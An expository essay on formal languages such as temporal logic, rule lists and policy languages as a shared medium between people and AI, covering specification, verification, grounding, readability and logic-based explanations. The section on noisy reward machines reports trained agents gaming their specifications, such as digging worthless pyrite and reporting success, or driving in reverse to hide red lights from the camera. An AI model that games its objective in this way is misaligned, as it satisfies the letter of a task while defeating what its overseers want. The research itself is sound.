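# Formal languages as a shared medium between people and AI systems

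## What a formal language is and what people do with one

A formal language has exact rules for which expressions belong to it (its syntax) and what each of them means (its semantics). Arithmetic, programming languages and the notations of logic are all formal languages. Ordinary English is not, because no exact rules determine what "keep the noise down tonight" permits. Engineers have long used logic to state what hardware and software must do. Some AI researchers now propose using formal languages between people and AI systems. A person would state a goal or a limit, and a machine would give its reasons, in a form that a computer can check exactly and a person can in principle read. It is a separate, empirical question whether the people who have to rely on such statements understand them.

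### One rule, spelled out

Among the instructions that McIlraith, in *Using Formal Languages*, a talk on AI safety, imagines giving to a household robot is not to vacuum while someone in the house is sleeping. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about how things change over time, has a short formula for it:

G(asleep → ¬vacuum)

The syntax of LTL starts from atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false at a given moment. This example has two, "asleep" (someone in the house is asleep) and "vacuum" (the vacuum is running). A writer combines them using ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if ... then", and a few operators for time, such as G for "always". The formula above follows these rules, but the string "asleep G → vacuum" does not, so a computer rejects it regardless of what its author meant.

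The semantics concerns traces. A trace is a record of the successive states a system passes through, and each state is simply a list of the atomic propositions that hold at that step. Any proposition missing from the list counts as false. "If A then B" is false in a state only where A holds and B does not. G followed by a formula is true in a state if the formula is true there and in every later state. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the trace's first state. Take two evenings of four steps each:

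| State | First evening | asleep → ¬vacuum | Second evening | asleep → ¬vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vacuum | true | vacuum | true |
| 1 | (nothing) | true | asleep, vacuum | false |
| 2 | asleep | true | asleep | true |
| 3 | asleep | true | (nothing) | true |

The first evening satisfies the rule. The second violates it because in state 1 somebody fell asleep while the robot was running. G requires the rule to hold in every state, so the formula allows no time to react, even though many people would call it good behavior that the robot had stopped by state 2.

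The check is exact only once the states are labeled. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe the link to the world as a labeling function, which marks each state with the propositions that hold in it. A bedroom sensor, for example, might determine where "asleep" holds. If the sensor misses a sleeping baby, the trace lists no one as asleep and the check finds no violation.

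A formula B is a logical consequence of a formula A, or follows from A, if every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B. For example, G(vacuum → ¬asleep), "whenever the vacuum runs, nobody is asleep", follows from the robot's rule, and the two formulas hold on exactly the same traces. It does not follow that the robot ever vacuums, since an evening it spends in its dock also satisfies the rule. A computer can check whether B follows from A by searching for a trace that satisfies A and violates B, but this search can be slow. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) note in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* that deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula on finite traces is PSPACE-complete. This means that every known method can take time exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case.

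### The operators for time, and where they mislead

LTL has four common temporal operators. The readings below follow Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how students and researchers misunderstand the logic.

| Formula | Name | True in a state when |
|---|---|---|
| G x | always | x holds there and in every later state |
| F x | eventually | x holds there or in some later state |
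| X x | next | x holds in the state that follows |
| x U y | until | y holds there or later, and x holds in every state before that |

These operators can be nested. GF x means that x holds infinitely often, and FG x means that from some point on x always holds. G(x → F y) means that whenever x holds, y holds at the same moment or later, so it can express the requirement that every request gets a response.

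English speakers can easily misread the LTL operator U, "until". Suppose the owner writes ¬vacuum U awake, "stay off until everyone is awake", and the household then sleeps through the entire record. A robot that stays off throughout has obeyed the English sentence but violated the formula, because x U y requires y to happen. Logicians use a separate operator, "weak until", for the English reading. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) defines it as (x U y) ∨ G x, meaning that either the ordinary until holds or x holds forever. Also, x U y doesn't require x to stop when y arrives, so a robot that stays off all morning after everyone has woken still satisfies the formula.

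The "next" operator, X, can give unexpected results at the end of a record. An owner who wants to give the robot one step to react might write G(asleep → X ¬vacuum). The second evening now passes, but the first fails even though nothing went wrong, because someone is asleep in state 3 and there is no state 4 in which the vacuum could be off. Fionda and colleagues give a similar example, in which a delivery robot must charge in the step after its battery runs low. If "low" holds in the last state, the trace violates the rule whatever else happened. Here too there is a second operator, "weak next", which counts as true at the end of a trace. *LeanLTL* (2025) presents it alongside the strong version.

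The order of symbols also matters, and specialists sometimes get it wrong. In one formula, the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues includes the requirement that a robot keep off an epoxy floor, written as ¬G epoxy. By the tutorial's own definitions, this means "not always on the epoxy", which is true of any robot that is off the epoxy at least once. The requirement to keep off it altogether is written G ¬epoxy.

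### Numbers, rules and permissions

LTL has no clock and no quantities. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic statements compare a measured value with a threshold, and its operators carry a time interval. Another of McIlraith's household instructions is to make sure that bath water is between 38 and 43 °C immediately before someone gets in. If "immediately before" means the last minute, and the clock starts when that minute does, the condition is

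G[0,60] (temp ≥ 38 ∧ temp ≤ 43)

or, aloud, "at every moment from second 0 to second 60, the temperature is at least 38 and at most 43 degrees." Somebody had to choose the 60, since the English sentence does not contain it. STL also has a graded semantics, called robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For this one it is the smallest margin to either limit over the minute. Water that ranges from 39.5 to 42 degrees scores 1.0, the distance from 42 to 43. Water that touches 43.4 scores −0.4, a violation.

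A rule set is a group of if-then rules that together give a model's prediction. Where the rules stand in a fixed order, researchers call it a rule list or decision list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built an algorithm that finds such ordered lists, and one of its results predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It has three rules and a default:

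```
if age is 18 to 20 and sex is male         -> yes
else if age is 21 to 23 and 2 or 3 priors  -> yes
else if more than 3 priors                 -> yes
else                                       -> no
```

Read aloud, the top line is "if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend." The semantics is that the first rule whose condition is true gives the prediction, so "else" means that a line applies only if none of the lines above it did. A 19-year-old man with five prior offenses meets the conditions of both the top rule and the rule about more than three priors. The prediction is "yes" whichever of the two rules comes first, but in this order the recorded reason is his age and sex. If the rule about priors were on top, the reason would be his prior offenses. Unordered rule sets, known as decision sets, need a further convention for cases where two rules disagree.

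A logic program is a set of if-then statements about objects and relations from which a computer can draw conclusions. The conclusion stands to the left of the sign ":-", which reads as "if". Two lines in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, are enough for the robot:

```
may_vacuum(Room) :- \+ sleeper_in(Room).
sleeper_in(bedroom).
```

Suppose a logic program contains the rule "The robot may vacuum a room if it cannot be shown that someone is sleeping there" and the fact "Someone is sleeping in the bedroom." Asked whether the robot may vacuum the bedroom, the computer answers no. Asked about the study, it answers yes, because the program contains nothing about the study. Prolog treats whatever it cannot deduce as false, as *Drawing Prolog Search Trees* (2020) explains to students. A person who reads Prolog's sign \+ as plain "not" will think the program has established that nobody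 is sleeping in the study. Some designers try to prevent such misreadings through wording. *Logical English* (Kowalski, 2022) describes a restricted English that translates into logic programs and is intended for readers with no training in computing, logic or mathematics.

Policy languages state who may do what. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, is a recent one, and Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, illustrate it with an application for to-do lists:

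```
forbid (
  principal in Team::"interns",
  action == Action::"CreateList",
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
);
```

The rule "No one on the interns team may create a list in TinyTodo" is clear by itself, but its effect in Cedar depends on conventions outside it. Cedar denies every request that no "permit" policy covers, and a "forbid" policy overrides any permit. Deleting the rule would therefore not by itself let interns create lists. Cedar also ignores any policy that causes an error when it runs, so a prohibition with, say, a misspelled attribute name in its condition may prohibit nothing. Cedar's designers supply a separate checker that catches such errors beforehand.

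### Checking one trace and checking them all

To check a finished trace, a computer breaks the formula into its parts and fills in a table like the one for the two evenings, working from the last state back to the first. "Always x" is true in a state if x is true there and "always x" is true in the next state. "x until y" is true in a state if y is true there, or if x is true there and "x until y" is true in the next state. The answer is the whole formula's entry in the column for state 0. The work grows with the length of the trace times the number of parts, so even long traces can be checked quickly.

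A system that is still running is harder to judge, because its trace has not ended. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give a monitor three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The vacuuming rule stays inconclusive until the robot breaks it, and then it is permanently false. "The robot eventually vacuums" stays inconclusive until the robot vacuums, and then it is true. "The robot keeps coming back to vacuum" stays inconclusive however long the robot is observed, unless the observer also knows something about how the system works. In one of Bollig's examples, the system is built so that either an error or a harmless signal will occur, but not both, and only once. A monitor that detects the harmless signal can therefore immediately rule out any future error.

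Model checking is the separate task of checking every trace that a system could produce. The two propositions of the vacuuming rule allow four states, so there are 1,048,576 conceivable traces of just ten steps. A model checker exhaustively explores a mathematical model of the system instead of replaying the traces one at a time. If some behavior of the model breaks the formula, the checker returns that behavior as a counterexample. For example, a robot might look for sleepers before it starts and then vacuum for three steps without looking again. A hundred recorded evenings might all pass, but the model checker would return something like the second evening above, in which a person falls asleep just after the robot starts.

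The stronger result holds for the model, and applying it to the real system requires the stronger assumption that the model is accurate. Bollig warns that a model that deliberately leaves details open may contain behavior the real system could never show. Models can also omit behavior that does occur, and Tumova and colleagues list a perfect model among the assumptions that fail in practice.

### Checking the system and checking the specification

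A specification is a formal-language statement of what a system must or must not do. Everything in the previous paragraphs was verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification captures what people want.

The vacuuming rule shows how far a formula can be from what its author wants. A robot that never leaves its dock passes verification. The owner might notice and add F vacuum, which requires the robot to clean at some point. A robot that wakes everybody up and then cleans still passes, because the formula forbids sleeping and vacuuming at the same time without specifying which should give way. No model checker will find this problem, because the robot satisfies the formula. As Greenman and colleagues put it, there are no safeguards here. A tool applies the property it receives, whether or not its author understood it.

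Software can help people validate a formula by generating examples that satisfy it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving situations from an international standard into STL, describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals for a formula. If the user sees a signal that was never meant to count, they revise the formula. The researchers found that they needed the tool themselves, even though they have backgrounds in logic.

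### Four tasks for a person

Greenman and colleagues separate three of the skills involved in "understanding a formula". Paraphrasing means putting a formula into English, such as "x is always true" for "not F(not x)". Writing goes the other way, from "x holds after one or more steps" to X(F(x)). Predicting what a formula implies for a case means deciding whether a trace satisfies the formula, as with the two evenings.

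People can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and their error rates differ widely. A student who paraphrases "Red U Green" as "red is on until green is on" has given an acceptable answer, but it reveals little about their understanding, because the English word "until" leaves unclear whether they know that green must come on. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces after their first round of surveys, partly to test for this.

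The fourth task is validation by a person, who judges whether a specification captures what is wanted. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw a starting position and a specification for one team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. In logical terms, they were judging whether "our team wins" follows from the specification. A specification failed if some plan satisfied it and still lost, or if no plan could satisfy it. The task was measurable because winning the game has an exact definition. The owner of a vacuuming robot, by contrast, can compare the formula only with their own sense of what a quiet evening is.

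Researchers often call formal languages "interpretable", but the word has a definite meaning only relative to a task of this kind and a group of people who can do it correctly. Siu and colleagues quote a formula from the research literature that contains the clause G[470,491](z < 1.69). Anyone who has learned the notation can read this as "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491". It is much harder to see whether a machine that obeys the clause will do what its user needs.

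## The argument for formal languages between people and AI

Language models now take instructions in ordinary English, so anyone who proposes logic for the purpose has to say what it adds. The case rests on five premises:

1. A statement in a formal language has exactly one meaning.
2. The meaning of a long statement follows from the meanings of its parts.
3. Computers can reason soundly with such statements and check systems against them.
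4. Engineers can make an AI system follow such statements, or can produce statements that faithfully describe what it does.
5. The people concerned can read them.

If all five hold, formal languages are a good basis for explaining what an AI system does, overseeing it and holding someone accountable for its decisions.

### Who argues for what

McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects that people will mostly talk to computers in natural language, but she argues for using formal languages where precision matters, as in safety-critical systems. She says a computer can interpret a formal statement unambiguously, the statement's meaning builds up from its parts, and sound methods exist for drawing conclusions from it. She adds that engineers can use established techniques to prove programs correct or to construct them so that they are correct from the start. These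 advantages all concern what a computer can do with a statement, and she does not list ease of reading for people among them.

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that an AI system needs symbols for dealing with people, and leave open whether it needs them for its own reasoning. Without symbols, people would have to learn the system's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images and recorded movements. Kambhampati and colleagues think that exchanging only raw data would put an intolerable load on people. For example, to keep a robot vacuum out of the nursery, its owner would have to compare many recordings until the robot picked up the pattern, instead of telling it in one sentence. The symbols should be ones that people already understand, because there is little reason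 to expect the abstractions a system learns by itself to match human ones.

Wing's argument in *Trustworthy AI* is about checking. Engineers traditionally prove M ⊨ P, "the system M satisfies the property P", often with an explicit description of the system's environment. For a machine-learned model, Wing proposes to prove D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data. D has to cover data the model has not yet been given, so somebody must state in advance what future cases will look like. Wing admits that the assumptions in this description may be the same ones used to build the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) draws on fifteen principles by Seshia and colleagues, one of which is to prove a whole system safe by combining proofs about its components. But some components have no formal specification; for example, nobody has written a formula over pixels that defines a pedestrian.

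*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) derives interpretability from a description of the user. Its "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary, a way of assigning a value to each word, and limited time or computing capacity. Such a user might judge an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and therefore "small and round" to degree 0.27, the product of the two. A model is interpretable for this user under three conditions. First, each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. Second, the concepts must fix the output, so if the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background cannot change the answer. Third, the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can work through, so a rule with a thousand conditions would not be interpretable for a human, even if its meaning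 were exact.

McIlraith and Wing argue for exactness and say little about human readers. Kambhampati and colleagues argue from the needs of human readers, but they ask for familiar words. A person who understands "asleep" and "vacuum" may still misread a formula that joins them with "until".

### Exactness and composition

*FASTRIC* (2025) disputes the need for a special notation. Language models can carry out instructions written in natural language, so experts in a field can describe how an interaction should go without learning logic. Engineers can then measure how closely the recorded behavior conforms to that description, instead of proving that it must. But *FASTRIC* also says that no systematic framework exists for specifying and verifying prompts that govern several turns of conversation. It proposes a specification language for these prompts that maps onto finite-state machines,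 which are formal models with a fixed list of states and exact rules for moving between them. Verification still relies on this formal model, though the user no longer sees it.

The premise that meaning builds up from parts has experimental support, at least for machines. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry out tasks stated in a formal language. An agent first learned from labeled recordings to recognize simple properties, such as whether it was at a red object or at a triangle. It then scored its own attempts at new tasks by combining these properties according to the rules of the language. One task, in a grid world of colored shapes, was to visit a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, while avoiding all triangles. These agents reached the maximum average score of 1.00. Agents that had instead learned to associate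 whole LTL formulas with behavior averaged −0.84, the same as the random behavior in the recordings.

Combining learned functions makes this possible with little data. Five properties allow 2^(2^5), or about 4.3 billion, logically distinct conditions. Li and colleagues estimated progress toward any of them from ten learned functions, one for each property and one for each negation, by taking the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and". These estimates are approximate. For example, an agent next to a red circle and a green triangle gets a high estimate for "red and triangle" even if the only red triangle is far away. The researchers used the estimates only to guide learning, so an error can slow an agent down but does not change what counts as success.

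### Tying symbols to the world

The labeling function ties symbols such as "asleep" to the world, a task AI researchers call "grounding". Li and colleagues acknowledge that a formal language is unambiguous only over its vocabulary, and that ambiguity in the propositions themselves "remains a concern".

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, shows how an exact specification goes wrong when the grounding is uncertain. In its simplest example, a robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. It has only an estimated probability of gold for each cell of the map. One method treats a cell as gold if its estimate is above 50%. A nearby cell of pyrite had an estimate of 60%, so the robot often dug there and went straight to the depot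 without any gold, having completed the task only according to its own labels.

Another method keeps the probabilities but treats every dig as independent. If a cell has an estimated 30% chance of containing gold, two digs raise the robot's calculated chance of having gold to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and ten digs to 97%. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the chance stays at 30% however often the robot digs. Robots trained with this method dug at the same cell over and over.

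The same paper includes a simulated car with a penalty for running red lights and only a forward-facing camera. Although the rule about red lights was exact, agents trained with yes-or-no labels often crossed the intersection in reverse, which kept the light out of view.

The method that worked best directly estimates task progress from the whole history. It did about as well as an agent with access to the true labels. However, it needed separate training for each task, with 2,000 labeled episodes in each of the larger environments. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, went further and learned the task specification itself from noisy labels. Their agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten specifications.

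Such methods deal with error, which is possible only where there is a right answer, as there is in chemistry for what counts as gold. Two members of a household may disagree about whether a grandfather dozing in front of the television is "asleep", and a more accurate sensor will not settle the disagreement. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want the grounding to approximate how the end user would apply the word. They consider labels from crowd workers good enough for everyday concepts, on which people mostly agree, but expect specialized fields to need examples from the people who supply the terms. They also expect every learned grounding to be noisy, and suggest that systems either tolerate the noise or ask the user to resolve a mismatch.

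Proponents can also reply that formal structure limits where doubt about meaning can arise. In the vacuuming rule, only "asleep" and "vacuum" are open to interpretation, because "always" and "if ... then" have fixed definitions. The English instruction contains the same two unclear words, and its grammar can be ambiguous too.

### What checking can and cannot guarantee

The most confident recent claims for formal verification concern computer security. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), it can ensure that an AI agent operates only within approved systems and that access controls strictly govern what a process can read or write. Such a proof covers all possible conditions, whereas fixing individual flaws covers only those already found.

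High assurance has been expensive. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) calls formal methods essential where failure would be catastrophic and gives NASA as an example. The agency spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line application to reduce bugs to 0.01 per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in average professional code. *AI Security Priorities* expects AI coding agents to make verification cheaper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British research program, has made a similar bet. In May 2026 it narrowed its focus to tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

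Proofs about the behavior of a whole AI model are much further off. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but says current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists formal verification and AI systems built with formal guarantees as research topics.

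Some theorists argue that verification can never be complete. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents the theorem stated in its title. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses information theory to reach a related limit. For any sound verification system of a very general kind, some cases contain more information than the system can capture, however much computing power it has.

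These results rule out a checker that recognizes every safe program, but a designer can still choose one program that is simple enough to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is far more pessimistic about general AI, but it too accepts that engineers can avoid the logical barrier by restricting what they try to verify. The deeper the properties they check, the simpler the environments they can consider. On this view, engineers could prove that an agent cannot open a certain file, but not that it will treat people well everywhere.

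### Making the system match the statement

*Agents as Software* (2026) describes a basic design choice between letting an AI agent act freely while monitoring it and restricting it to writing code that must pass formal verification before it runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring during operation was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. That is a serious limit for agents with long tasks. In one surveyed study, a system intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions, but this did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

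Other researchers leave the system as it is and describe it in symbols. Kambhampati and colleagues built a program that answers questions such as "why this plan and not the one I expected?" It samples the behavior of an opaque system and builds a partial model of it in the user's own terms. It might answer that the expected plan would have violated a condition on one of its actions. The model is an approximation, as the researchers acknowledge, and the program attaches a degree of uncertainty to each part of it.

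Barbiero and colleagues distrust explanations made after the fact. A model can combine its inputs in many ways that give almost identical predictions, so an explanation may fit the predictions without describing how the model made them. They prefer to build models whose predictions depend on named concepts, and they conclude that this need not reduce accuracy.

Their experiments give narrower support than that. They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that could use only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text). Adding a second component that was not confined to the concepts closed most of the gap. When the researchers switched this component off in their best model, its perplexity rose to roughly that of the concept-only model. Much of the fluency therefore came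 from the component that the concepts do not describe.

Barbiero and colleagues also examined Steerling-8B, a larger language model built around some 33,000 labeled concepts. About 500 of these concepts accounted for nearly all of a prediction, but the researchers say that 500 are hard for a person to inspect. Cutting the number to 16 made the model worse at predicting text.

### What a specification leaves out

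A specification can be exact, well grounded and strictly obeyed, and still omit something that matters. In another of McIlraith's household instructions, a robot has to help someone out of a car. It should open the nearest door, help the person stand up, move them clear of the door, close it and walk them to the sidewalk. She points out that completing half of these steps should not earn half of the reward, because the person would be left in the road. Unlike a reward added up step by step, a formula that requires the whole sequence gives no credit for stopping halfway. But the instruction doesn't mention traffic, so a robot that led the person between moving cars would still satisfy it if they reached the sidewalk.

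Money can't make up for a missing specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that sells formal methods, opens with aliens who will spare humanity in exchange for a fully verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Governments fill warehouses with mathematicians and succeed. The work is expensive but possible because a compiler has a fairly definite task, which is to translate programs without changing what they do. The same mathematicians could not prove that a household robot is considerate until somebody had written down what that requires. More generally, Wing argues in *Trustworthy AI* that nobody has yet formalized properties such as transparency and ethics, that perhaps nobody can, and that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized".

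The vocabulary may also be too small. Suppose an owner switches the vacuum off by hand whenever she is on the phone, which is mostly in the evening. A system with a symbol for "evening" but none for "on the phone" may conclude that she wants no vacuuming in the evening. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system may settle on a wrong hypothesis like this when it lacks the words for the right one, and they recommend that it always keep some uncertainty about what it has inferred. Their explanation program can detect a gap in its vocabulary when it finds no explanation in the user's terms, but it can miss the gap if a wrong explanation happens to fit.

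Proponents fairly reply that English instructions leave things out too. The meaning of a formal specification at least stays fixed while people examine it, and software can show them behavior that it would allow. For specifications of data, Wing suggests starting with one small enough to check by hand and refining it in rounds. But a person still has to notice that the instruction about the car leaves out traffic, and they can notice what a specification leaves out only if they understand what is in it.

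### Whether people can read it

Two computers that apply the same semantics will agree on whether a trace satisfies a formula, but the semantics doesn't ensure that two people will. This matters most for accountability. A computer can establish which rule produced a decision, but an auditor has to understand the rule to judge whether it was the right one.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when operators barely understand a signal that is clear to engineers. In *Design of Formal Languages and Interfaces*, Spichkova recounts how software failures caused the machine to give patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In some cases it displayed poorly documented error codes instead of full warnings, and operators continued the treatment. Spichkova reports that most engineers find formal methods too hard to understand and use. She argues that even small changes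 could make formal languages much easier for an average engineer to use, because their designers have pursued soundness and mathematical elegance and neglected readability.

The other arguments for readability are weaker than they look. Li and colleagues call formal languages an "intuitive and expressive interface" for specifying tasks, but their experiments measured how well agents learned, not whether people found the language intuitive. Barbiero and colleagues give the most careful derivation, but they assume a reader who, unlike the students and researchers who misread LTL's "until", already has a formal language with an exact meaning for every symbol.

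A proponent could answer that most people need never see a formula, because a language model can translate their English and a computer can check the result. Li and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models can turn English task descriptions into formal ones without special training. But someone still has to confirm that the translation means what the user meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that such translations usually follow the formal language's syntax but capture the intended meaning much less often, so a proof built on one may give false assurance. A specialist could check each translation, but the user would then rely on the specialist's understanding.

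Exactness and composition follow from how a language is defined, and mathematicians can prove that a checking method is sound, but readability is an empirical claim about people. Barbiero and colleagues similarly hold that analysis or measurement can settle whether a model has the formal properties they define, but that user studies could refute the claim that "a human can correctly predict or intervene on this model's behaviour". In the 1980s, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a related standard, under which a machine's findings count as understood only if people perform better after studying them.

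## Logical explanations of a model's decisions and what they guarantee

The argument for formal languages assumes that engineers can produce statements that faithfully describe what an AI system does. Logic best supports this assumption for models that sort cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". For such a model, a computer can prove that certain facts about a case were enough to settle the decision, or that changing certain facts could have changed it.

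### Why this decision, and why not another

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, defines both kinds of explanation. Suppose a model κ puts a case v in class c, and write vᵢ for the value of feature i in that case. An abductive explanation is a set X of features whose values force the decision, whatever the other features are:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

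A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features whose change can alter the decision while everything else stays the same:

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Both sets must also be minimal, which means that the condition fails if any one feature is removed.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if (income ∧ ¬default) ∨ guarantor. An applicant has an income, has never defaulted and has no guarantor, so the model approves the loan. Her income and clean record guarantee this result because they make the part in parentheses true. Neither is enough alone, since the model refuses anyone without a guarantor who lacks an income or has defaulted. The abductive explanation is therefore {income, no default}. The contrastive explanations are {income} and {default}, because changing either would make the model refuse her. The missing guarantor appears in none of these explanations,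 since the model would approve her with or without one.

A computer can derive each kind of explanation from the other. An abductive explanation must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free to change, and the decision could change with them. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that meet this condition, known as minimal hitting sets. For example, the only minimal set that hits both {income} and {default} is {income, default}. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and the minimal sets that hit {income, default} are {income} and {default}.

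When the applicant also has a guarantor, the model would refuse her only if she lost the guarantor and also either lost her income or defaulted. The contrastive explanations are {income, guarantor} and {default, guarantor}. Their minimal hitting sets, {guarantor} and {income, default}, are her two abductive explanations. Both are correct and minimal, although the first is shorter.

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would get the loan approved, and a contrastive explanation gives only part of the answer. Suppose the applicant has an income, a default and no guarantor. One contrastive explanation is {default}, but clearing the default helps only if the applicant keeps the income. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) therefore define an explanation that lists both the values to change and the values to keep, in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. For this applicant, it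 would be "clear the default and keep your income, and the model will approve the loan with or without a guarantor." They computed such explanations for tree ensembles and neural networks. The explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular methods, which return a single altered case with no guarantee about similar ones.

### Dropping features one at a time

The standard algorithm starts with all the features fixed at their actual values and tries to release them one by one. At each step it calls a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exists. The solver looks for an input that agrees with the features still fixed but gets a different decision. If there is none, the algorithm drops the feature for good. Otherwise it fixes the feature again. For the applicant without a guarantor, it runs as follows:

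| Feature released | Values still fixed | Refused case the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | income, no default | none | drop |
| default | income | income, default, no guarantor | keep |
| income | no default | no income, no default, no guarantor | keep |

One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed when more of the others were fixed is still needed when fewer are. But the algorithm can't test the features separately and then drop all the ones that turn out to be unnecessary. For example, the applicant with a guarantor could lose either her guarantor or her income and still get the loan, but not both.

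The order of release also determines which explanation she sees. If the algorithm releases the guarantor first, it returns {income, no default}. If it releases her income first, it returns {guarantor}. This matters when a feature is sensitive. In the rule list for predicting reoffending, the prediction for a 19-year-old man with five prior offenses has two abductive explanations: {age, sex} and {prior offenses}. A court that saw only the second would not learn that his age and sex were enough by themselves to produce the prediction. Marques-Silva describes algorithms that list all the explanations, and a separate query that checks whether a given feature occurs in any of them. That query is fast for decision trees but very hard in the worst case for random forests and neural networks.

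Finding the explanation with the fewest features is harder than finding a minimal one, from which no feature can be removed. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes a shortcut that uses contrastive explanations. The smallest set that includes at least one feature from each of them, called the minimum hitting set, is the shortest abductive explanation. Computing this set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers can often do it in practice.

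### From decision trees to neural networks

A computer can find an abductive explanation for a decision tree's prediction without a general-purpose solver. For each path that leads to a different prediction, it lists the features on which the case fails the path's tests. A minimal set with at least one feature from every list is an abductive explanation, because fixing the values of those features blocks all these paths. The explanation can be much shorter than the path the case took. In a tree for classifying tic-tac-toe boards that Marques-Silva analyzes, the path tests five squares, but two of them are enough to force the prediction. He concludes that even models people regard as readable need such explanations.

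The problem is also easy for monotonic models, in which raising a feature never lowers the result. Marques-Silva's example is a course grade computed from several marks. To test whether the homework mark matters, a computer only has to try the lowest and highest possible homework marks. If both give an A, so does every mark in between. The problem is hard in the worst case for rule lists, rule sets and random forests, but solvers usually handle it well, including for forests with thousands of nodes.

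Logical explanations of neural networks are hard to compute in theory and slow to compute in practice. In 2022 Marques-Silva put the limit on network size at a few tens of neurons. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) worked with an image classifier that has about 230,000 nonlinear units and 17.2 million parameters. A standard explanation took more than seven hours per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

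The guarantee at this scale is weaker in two ways. First, it holds only near the original image. In the seven-hour runs, each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, about 6% of its range, so the explanation does not cover every possible value of the other features.

Second, the solver can run out of time while testing a feature, and the algorithm then has to keep that feature even though it may not matter. In a small example with nine features from breast cancer data, the explanation contained three features, but the solver had found a decision-changing input for only one of them. In the seven-hour runs it found none, so there is no evidence that any of the roughly 730 features in the average explanation was needed. De Palma and colleagues instead mark such features as unresolved and let them vary while testing the rest. This took under two hours per image and found decision-changing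 inputs for 467 features, leaving 266 unresolved.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by computing cautious upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs. If these bounds rule out a different decision, the proof is valid, but loose bounds leave unnecessary features in the explanation. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where exact methods ran out of time or memory, the main search took about 32 minutes per image, and more than half of the 1,024 pixels remained in the explanation.

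For language models, researchers have proved much narrower statements. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced some learned components of a GPT-2-sized model with short programs. It then verified only one small circuit, which closes quotation marks, on 1,280 specified prompts.

### Rules fitted to imitate a model

Most common explanation tools avoid these difficulties by approximating. LIME samples inputs around a case and fits a simple model to the original model's outputs. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to the decision, and Anchor uses sampling to find features that seem to determine it. Because these tools do not check every input, their explanations can be wrong. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined and an approved loan application.

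A fitted rule can misdescribe a model even when the two nearly always agree. Suppose a model approved 20 of a bank's last 1,000 applicants only because they had a guarantor. The rule "approve if income and no default" matches the model on the other 980, or 98%, but is wrong about these 20. An applicant refused because of a default could reverse the decision by finding a guarantor, but would not learn this from the rule.

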